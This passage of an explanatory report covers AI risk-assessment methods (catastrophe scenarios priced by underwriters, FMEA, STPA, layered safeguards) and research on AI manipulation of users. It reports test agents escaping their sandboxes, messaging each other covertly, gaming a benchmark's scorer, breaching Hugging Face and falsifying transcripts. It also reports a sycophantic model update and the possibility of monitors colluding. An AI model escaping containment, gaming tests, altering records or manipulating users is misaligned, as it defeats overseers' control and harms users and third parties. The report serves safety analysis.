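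These tools may miss governance capture because they take in a prompt, a product, a technology or a scenario of use, which would not normally include who pays the safety reviewers or who chooses their tests. A team could describe the review process in place of the product and ask the same questions about it, but none of the studies above tried this.

### Putting numbers on imagined catastrophes

A company that has listed possible harms still has to decide how much to spend on preventing each one. For that it needs some idea of how often each failure will happen and what it will cost, but there are no records to consult for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulatory capture, and three co-authors, proposes a way to estimate both.

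One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The organisation in charge, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government agency, combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the story and the figures, and commissions another story. Decision-makers use the combined figures to inform their judgement.

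The story sets out who does what, in what order and circumstances. Ideally it has a turning point, a step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist gets an AI model to help design a nerve agent and releases the agent on the New York subway. The request to the model is a turning point, because a monitoring system could detect it and the authorities could then watch laboratories or warn passengers.

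The mathematics begins with a standard formula from insurance:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i = 1 to N(t)

- X(t) is the total loss up to time t.
- N(t) is the number of loss-causing events up to time t. The model treats it as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- Zᵢ is the loss from event number i. Each loss is an independent draw from the same range of possible losses.

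If three frauds in a year cost $4 million, $1 million and $7 million, N is 3 and X is $12 million. Nobody knows the number or size of the frauds before the year begins, but the expected loss is the average number of events a year, λ (lambda), multiplied by the average loss per event, ξ (xi).

*Dark Speculation* divides events into three classes: those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Its label for the last class is *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Writing a story moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, and if the event then happens it joins the observed class. Total risk is the sum of all three, but nobody can estimate the unimagined part. The paper therefore estimates the other two and calls the result the "process-knowable risk estimate". For sudden losses, it is:

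expected yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and ξ is their average cost. The underwriters supply both figures for imagined events, and each additional type of event adds its own term.

Suppose an insurer covers products like the example assistant and has recorded two large frauds in four years, costing $20 million each on average. That is a rate of 0.5 a year and an expected annual loss of $10 million. A team then writes a story in which attackers take over the assistant's memory and email tool and, in one day, send convincing payment requests from hundreds of thousands of users' own accounts. The underwriters estimate a rate of 0.01 a year and a cost of $5 billion for this attack, which adds $50 million to the expected annual loss. An attack that has never happened now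 accounts for five-sixths of the $60 million total.

That total is an average over many years, and almost no actual year comes close to it, because the imagined attack doesn't occur in about 99 years out of 100. The yearly variance, λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss, gives a better sense of the danger. If every loss were average in size, σ² would be zero, and the standard deviation of yearly losses would rise from about $14 million without the imagined event to about $500 million with it. If the underwriters' figures are right, an insurer that looked only at past frauds would hold far too little in reserve.

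The paper also calculates the error in an analyst's estimate when the analyst does not take part. If π is the chance that this analyst would have allowed for the imagined event anyway, the estimate differs from the full one by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. With π at 20%, the analyst's estimate in the example is $40 million a year too low.

### The precedent in terrorism insurance

Insurers in the United States already do something similar. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The government's 2024 request for data describes a car bomb that explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. It specifies the amounts of explosive and caesium and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted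 business and the compensation due to injured workers.

This precedent supports only half of the proposal. The Atlanta exercise estimates what an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. An insurer can calculate the cost from the buildings and employees it covers in the affected districts. Underwriters assessing an AI catastrophe would also have to estimate its probability, and the terrorism exercise does not show that they can.

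*Dark Speculation* separates the work of writing a disaster story from the work of estimating its frequency, which is a useful model for other teams. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is poorly placed to judge that it is very unlikely. Underwriters who didn't write the story can read it sceptically and give it a low frequency.

The benefit depends on the underwriters not overreacting to the story. The paper shows that if they also overreact, an analyst who had ignored the story could avoid a mistake that the whole process leads to. In the invented example, suppose that a regulator delays any product with an expected loss above $100 million a year. The regulator would delay the assistant if the underwriters raised their estimate of the imagined attack's rate from just 1% to 1.8% a year. Carpenter and his co-authors warn against such mechanical rules for this reason.

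### How far to trust the numbers

The $60 million figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a 1% annual rate that is a judgement, and experience could take a century to correct it. Four years without such an attack would be 96% likely if the true rate were 1%, 67% likely if it were 10%, and more than 99% likely if it were 0.1%. The record is compatible with all three rates, but the total expected loss would be $60 million at 1%, $510 million at 10% and $15 million at 0.1%. A company should at least see the whole range before it acts on the middle figure.

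The paper's algebra makes the claim that analysts go wrong by not speculating look stronger than it is, because it measures their error against the speculators' own estimate. If the attack's true rate were one in 10,000 a year, the true expected loss would be $10.5 million. The analyst who ignored the story would be wrong by $0.5 million, and the underwriters by nearly $50 million. The model assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, but a group that had just read a frightening story might well err in one direction.

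To calculate the loss from a bomb attack, an underwriter needs details such as the street corner and the wind direction. Each added detail makes the event easier to picture but less likely, and the chance of that exact bomb exploding on that corner at that hour is practically zero. The probability therefore has to refer to a wider class of similar attacks, and somebody must decide how wide that class is. If two scenarios describe overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some of the risk twice.

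The method also fits sudden disasters much better than slow ones. The paper's full model includes a gradual part, consisting of a steady trend and random fluctuations, but the speculation process is designed to leave the estimate of that part unchanged. An assistant that shifts millions of users' beliefs a little each month, or a review team that becomes slightly more lenient every year, belongs mostly to the gradual part. Misuse is therefore the easiest of the three failures to treat this way.

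Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge several other problems. The model treats events as independent, but real attacks often come in clusters once criminals discover a weakness. Published stories could give criminals ideas, and an AI system working against its overseers could learn which failures they had prepared for and choose another. Keeping some stories private would reduce that danger, but fewer people could then check them. Analysts who have speculated at length may also come to believe they have imagined almost everything.

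Some conclusions hold even if the team misjudges how likely an attack is. Suppose delaying payment requests from a user's account would stop six in ten of the imagined attacks, and warning recipients would stop three in ten. The delay would prevent twice as much loss whether the attack comes once in ten years or once in a thousand, but the company still needs to estimate the rate to decide whether either measure is worth its cost.

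*Dark Speculation* presents a model but does not report a trial. It says that running the process is the best way to find out whether it is useless. A trial could not wait for catastrophes to happen, but it could give the same story to several groups of underwriters, keep the groups from conferring, and compare their figures. The Farsight study gives some reason to expect wide differences, since its reviewers barely agreed on how likely or severe much more ordinary harms were.

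## Turning imagined failures into safeguards

A pre-mortem and a search through past incidents can turn up a hundred possible failures when a team has only enough staff to guard against ten. Engineers in older industries have two established ways of working through such a list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they break a system into parts and score the ways each part can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they map who controls what and look for commands that could do harm even when every part works.

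### Scoring each part with FMEA

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) back to military technology of the 1940s and the Apollo missions. A team lists everything the system has to do, then works out how each function could fail, why, and with what effects. In the generic version that *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes, the team then scores each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it would be to notice). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

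The detection score is easy to get backwards, because a 10 means the failure is hardest to notice. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) printed the scale in reverse, which would move hidden failures down the list.

For the example assistant, a team might arrive at these invented scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
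|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users become emotionally dependent on the assistant and nobody notices | 8 | 6 | 9 | 432 |
| The assistant sends a routine email twice | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| The assistant goes offline for an hour | 5 | 7 | 2 | 70 |
| Attackers take over the email tool and steal people's savings | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The detection score is the main reason emotional dependence ranks so far ahead of the outage. Without it, the two would score 48 and 35. Engineers see an outage within minutes, whereas dependent users may give the assistant excellent ratings. A company that ranked failures only by how often customers complained would probably put the outage above emotional dependence.

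In the last row, the theft of people's savings wrongly ranks below a duplicate email, because a low score on one scale can cancel a high score on another. The scores also show only the order of harms, so a severity of 9 isn't three times as bad as a severity of 3. Losing one's savings is surely thousands of times worse than getting the same email twice.

Criticality analysis, an extension of FMEA, usually leaves out detection and ranks failures by severity and probability. That doesn't solve the problem, because a severe but unlikely failure (9 × 2) can still get the same score as a milder but more likely one (3 × 6). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies criticality analysis to a model that has learned during training to deceive the people who check its answers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and concludes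 that the criticality is extreme. Multiplying the two ratings would not support that conclusion, because a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 1 give only 10. The team needs a separate rule for the worst harms, such as requiring either a safeguard or a written reason for not having one whenever severity is 9 or 10.

Small disagreements between scorers can also change the order. If one person rates the email takeover's occurrence at 3 rather than 2, its product rises to 81 and it passes both the duplicate email and the outage. Disagreements of that size are likely, given how little the reviewers in the Farsight study agreed about severity and likelihood. Emotional dependence has a safer lead, since even scores of 6, 5 and 7 would give it 210. A team can therefore trust large gaps between scores but should treat small ones as ties.

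### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

STPA grew out of a theory of accidents that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents in complex systems that rely on software mostly come from unsafe interactions and poor control rather than broken parts. For example, a valve and the software controlling it can both work as designed, and a tank can still overflow because the software had no data showing that a pump was off.

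Analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, its picture of what is going on. Analysts then ask the four questions listed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) about every control action: could a hazard result if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time? Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen and write a constraint to prevent it.

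Suppose a user asks the example assistant to tell forty relatives that her father's funeral has moved to another church. The assistant is the controller, and sending an email is the control action. The losses to prevent are relatives missing the funeral and a private matter becoming known.

| The action is | How it could do harm |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The assistant prepares the emails and waits for an approval that the user doesn't know she has to give |
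| Given | The assistant explains the change by mentioning her quarrel with her brother, which is in its memory |
| Mistimed | The emails go out after some relatives have set off |
| Cut short | The assistant stops after 25 emails because her account is new and has reached its daily limit |

In the last case, the daily limit that the company introduced to stop fraud is working as intended, so the analysts look for a reason why the user might not find out that some of her messages weren't sent. The email tool might queue all forty messages and report success before the limit takes effect, so the assistant tells her that everyone has been informed. The resulting constraint is that the tool must report which messages it has actually sent, and the assistant must name the relatives it hasn't reached.

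A careful FMEA of the daily limit might well list "blocks honest emails" as a failure mode. It would be less likely to identify the false report of success, which arises from the interaction between the tool, the limit and the assistant.

The control structure also includes people, which makes governance capture easier to spot. At the company behind the example assistant, a safety reviewer controls the product team by approving or refusing its features. Her feedback consists of test results, but the product team chooses the tests. The diagram shows that her feedback, which should be independent, comes from the people she is supposed to control.

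A constraint has little value if the model can violate it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to move constraints outside the model, using the example of an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it overlaps with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) leads to two rules: an email must leave out anything private to someone other than its recipient, and the assistant must email every attendee immediately after any change to an event. A separate program would check each tool call and block it, allow it, require a further step or ask the user.

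Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With them, it found none, up to a fixed number of steps. This is a stronger assurance than a promise that the model will usually behave, but it depends on somebody labelling private data correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the checking program for a real product. They also chose a narrow assistant because exact safety requirements are hard to state for a general one. For the example assistant, such rules could cover its use of the email tool but not what the assistant says to the user at night about the user's brother.

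### What analysts have found in AI systems

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees thought FMEA and STPA could bring useful structure to their work, but expected difficulty fitting either method into such a fast-moving industry.

A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a text-to-image product. They examined how the training data was prepared, how the model was combined with its filters, and how an artist used the product. At these stages, FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 each. Applying one method to one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

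Both methods found a problem that the researchers had not seen reported before. A filter that removes non-English text from the training data could also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups might then find the product useless. STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the ethics team could deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, and the product team might never see what the output filter had blocked. The same researcher led both analyses using the same interviews and workshops, so the analyses were not independent and their equal totals are weak evidence of which method finds more.

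In a 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that controls insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps worked for AI with some adaptation, and that the method helped them detect hazards that build up from separate small problems.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Using STPA, he found causes that the sketch had not made explicit, including security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist. But the sketch was never meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He compares STPA with the workshops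 and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. None of those frameworks sets out a systematic way of finding hazards.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turned STPA into prompts for finding causes specific to AI. They stress that a hazard can arise even when every AI system involved operates exactly as its developers trained it. Their prompts cover one simple control arrangement and leave out systems with several AI agents.

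The most detailed recent study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), examines coding agents that AI companies use on their own software. The researchers modelled a typical company from public documents. They used STPA instead of FMEA, which catalogues the failures of individual parts and is less suited to risks that come from interactions. They found that a stop command could come too late, either because the company decides slowly or because the warning is stuck in a queue. Using a related method for examining early design documents, they also found that the companies' published frameworks name someone who may expand an AI system's use, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it and nobody with authority to pause the system. Such people may exist inside the companies, and Carlucci and colleagues note that other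 analysts might draw a different diagram from the same documents.

Mylius expects language models to take over part of this work, which would give analysts another system to examine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged request to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a falsified system description that misdirects the whole analysis.

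None of these studies measured whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents. The closest evidence is a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but the estimate is Google's own, made in hindsight, and it concerns reliability rather than manipulation or misuse.

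### Safeguard layers and shared causes

A team will usually want several safeguards against the worst failures. Suppose the company behind the example assistant uses three layers of protection against email fraud. The model refuses to write emails that pretend to come from a bank, a filter scans outgoing mail, and staff review accounts with unusual activity. Each layer misses 10% of fraudulent emails. If the layers are independent, an email that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, and only 0.1% get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

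Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause. The company developed and tested all three layers in English, and 1% of the fraudulent emails are in a language that none of them handles, so those emails all get through. The other misses, 9% for each layer, are still independent and let through another 0.07% (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09). The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times as much as before.

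| Design | Share that gets through | Out of 100,000 fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.10% | 100 |
| Three layers, a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% | 1,073 |
| Four layers, a tenth of misses shared | 1.01% | 1,007 |
| Three layers, a twentieth of misses shared | 0.59% | 586 |

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps, while halving the shared cause cuts the losses nearly in half. A manager who tests each layer separately won't see this, because the miss rate is 10% in every row of the table. To find the shared cause, the company has to send the same test emails through all the layers and count those that pass every one. The test emails have to include languages other than English, because English emails alone won't reveal the problem.

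These percentages also understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who, as Doshi and colleagues point out, may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success. At 1.07% per attempt, that chance is about 66%.

Layers that start out independent can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, functional resonance analysis, to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. In their model, one group sets the rules for the developers, the coding agent, the reviewers and the monitoring system. Over several months the group grants exceptions, drops monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leaves the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision looks reasonable, but all of them respond to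 the same pressures, such as the demand for productivity and staff tired of false alarms, and all of them reduce the margin of safety. Carlucci and colleagues call this "correlated control drift". They derived the pattern from published descriptions, so only a company's own records could show whether it is happening.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet. The agents escaped, gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July, and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, an internal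 research model that it never intended to release did most of this, and its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. OpenAI says both were trying to solve the test.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in all. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

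OpenAI had foreseen part of this. It designed its controls to prevent unauthorised outside connections and to let staff see what a model was doing on the network. It had not expected the agents to work together.

Several of the barriers looked separate. OpenAI isolated each agent's environment, controlled its network access by other means, and supplied software from an internal service so that agents had no need to contact public sites. But all the agents used that service, and it became the weak point in their isolation from both one another and the internet. At first, no component had to fail for agents to communicate. In May, they began leaving one another messages using the access OpenAI had given them to install software. METR understands that the service was not designed to keep its users apart, so an FMEA would probably have listed an outage or a corrupted file and missed the messages.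 An STPA team that drew every connection between agents would have had a better chance of finding this route, although that is easy to say in hindsight.

OpenAI had also removed several layers at once by a single decision. To measure what the models could do at full strength, it ran them without the safety classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added its products' standing instructions and software. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, on an attack it already knew about. Even if the layers work, a risk assessment for this kind of test should not count any of them as protection, since the test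 deliberately switches them off.

The attempts to get out were not independent either. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these are impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of them had the same reason to look for a way round the test. Once they could communicate, hundreds could use what one had discovered. The calculation for a persistent attacker assumes that attempts are independent, so it would have been too optimistic here.

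Monitoring produced warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused the internal service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared on 8 July. The incident response leaders had not understood what the earlier messages meant, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

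Carlucci and colleagues had published their analysis in June, and OpenAI's account includes both the late stop and the delayed warning they describe. This is only weak support for STPA, because they studied coding agents rather than security tests, and a long list of hazards will match something in almost any accident.

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It is adding two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster, and isolating or replacing the services that agents share. It also plans to test these barriers regularly, because a series of unrelated changes over several weeks can open an unintended gap.

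It is less certain whether the new monitoring will be independent. OpenAI is expanding its use of AI systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what had happened. Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that it saw attempts to alter records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check the report's claims. METR's main inquiry also did not cover the earlier warnings or the planned repairs.

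Mylius's analysis includes a monitor that is a second copy of the agent it watches, and he notes that the two might collude. Even if they don't, two copies of a model probably share many blind spots, so counting them as separate layers would repeat the mistake made with the three filters tested only in English.

A shared cause can also come from a supplier. ExploitGym's developers work outside OpenAI, and according to METR they did not mean to include impossible tasks. Any laboratory that ran the benchmark unchanged would have given its agents the same tasks and the same reason to cheat. A contractor that sets up tests for several laboratories could likewise give them all the same wrong network setting, and each laboratory might think the mistake was its own. The company behind the example assistant could reduce this risk by asking its contractor who else uses the same test environment and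 requiring it to tell every customer when one of them finds a fault.

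## Anticipating manipulation of users

Testing whether an assistant manipulates people is harder than testing whether an email tool reports the messages it failed to send, because the team first has to decide which kinds of influence it will accept. People often want to be persuaded, for example by a tutor or a weight-loss app.

### Two definitions of manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by how each influences people. Both involve AI outputs that are likely to change what users believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's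 decision-making.

On this account, manipulation always causes "process harm" because it weakens someone's ability to decide for themselves, even if they end up better off. "Outcome harm" is the damage that follows, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, an assistant might give sound reasons for a healthier diet to someone who then develops an eating disorder.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Somebody must market, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According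 to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

| | El-Sayed and colleagues | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not required | Not required for the distortion, but the technique must be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive |
| Effect | Likely damage to the person's decision-making | A material distortion of behaviour |
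| Harm | The process is harmful in itself | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The European Parliament pressed for the words about effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to change anyone's behaviour. But the outcome of a dispute about a flattering chatbot might still depend on whether flattery that emerged from training counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

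The bigger difference is that the Act requires significant harm. Suppose the example assistant spends a year telling a user that he is right about his brother, and the user stops phoning his brother. That is probably manipulation under the first definition, but a lawyer could reasonably doubt that the harm is significant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives two reasons for testing against a wider standard than the Act's. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and a small harm to each person may add up to a large one across society. A design team has the same reasons to use the wider definition for its tests and treat the Act as a minimum.

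### How a model learns to flatter

Developers can build a flattering assistant without intending to. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, a model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can include correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and the result of training depends on how much weight each one gets.

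Suppose the example assistant can answer the man with the difficult brother in two ways. An honest reply suggests that the brother may have a point. It scores 0.8 on the company's main quality signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the remaining weight, the totals are:

honest reply = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

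flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

When user approval has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher than the alternative, 0.74 to 0.66. At a weight of 0.4, the alternative scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking changes at a weight of one third, even though the replies and the users stay the same. A team that raises the weight in order to listen to its customers may not notice that it has crossed that point.

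Product metrics can have the same effect after training. If managers choose between two versions of the assistant by how often people come back, they will tend to keep the version that people find hardest to leave. El-Sayed and colleagues list several features that could make an assistant hard to leave, including praise, mirroring, and claims that the system depends emotionally on the user. Memory adds to the problem because it records the user's views, which the assistant can then confirm. Influence can also build up over a long conversation in steps too small to notice.

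### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update followed the training route closely. It combined several changes that OpenAI had found beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

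Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it provided them.

The expert testers' concerns before launch were vaguer than they now seem. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and users' approval against testers' unease about a problem they had not identified.

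The night before it began the rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm.

Under the release rules that followed, behaviour problems could block a launch. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected little change.

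In its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it could fail with users who have come to depend on the assistant, because they may stay satisfied for years.

Asking what might go wrong with the GPT-4o update would probably have produced a risk that was already on somebody's list, because OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in the model and researchers there were studying mirroring and emotional reliance. A more useful pre-mortem question would have been, "The update made people worse off, and they liked it. Which of our tests came out badly?" In April 2025 the answer was none, which would have revealed a missing test before launch without depending on a tester to find the right word for what felt wrong. Such a question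 is much easier to write once the failure is known.

### Measuring manipulation

The cheapest tests for manipulation involve no users. *DarkBench* (2025) is a set of 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", or design that steers people against their own interests, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. The researchers described each pattern, wrote some prompts by hand and had language models generate more. They ran the prompts on 14 models and used other models to judge the responses, and people checked samples of the judgments. A company could rerun such a test after every update. But because the prompts are meant to provoke these patterns, the results don't show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use.

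Akbulut and colleagues object that no benchmark can show whether manipulation works, because showing this requires a person who changes their mind. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, testing Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive in the other. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

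A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only the hidden goal. More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging another group with more. These are correlations, so the tested model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade the user.

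The model's influence also varied by topic and country. It was greatest on investments and smallest on health, where the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its assistant on American voters learns little about how it would influence Indian patients.

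The results of these experiments alone cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Talking to a model may change more minds than reading cards simply because people can ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count the manipulative cues separately.

The best evidence on persuasive power alone comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people, compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings shifted relative to those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

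| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

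Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Whether this was manipulation depends partly on whether the claims were true, and the participants could hardly tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. User ratings therefore cannot establish that an assistant argued honestly, so someone has to check its claims.

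The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect. An assistant that returns to the same subject every night might have a much larger one, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

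### Two developers' thresholds

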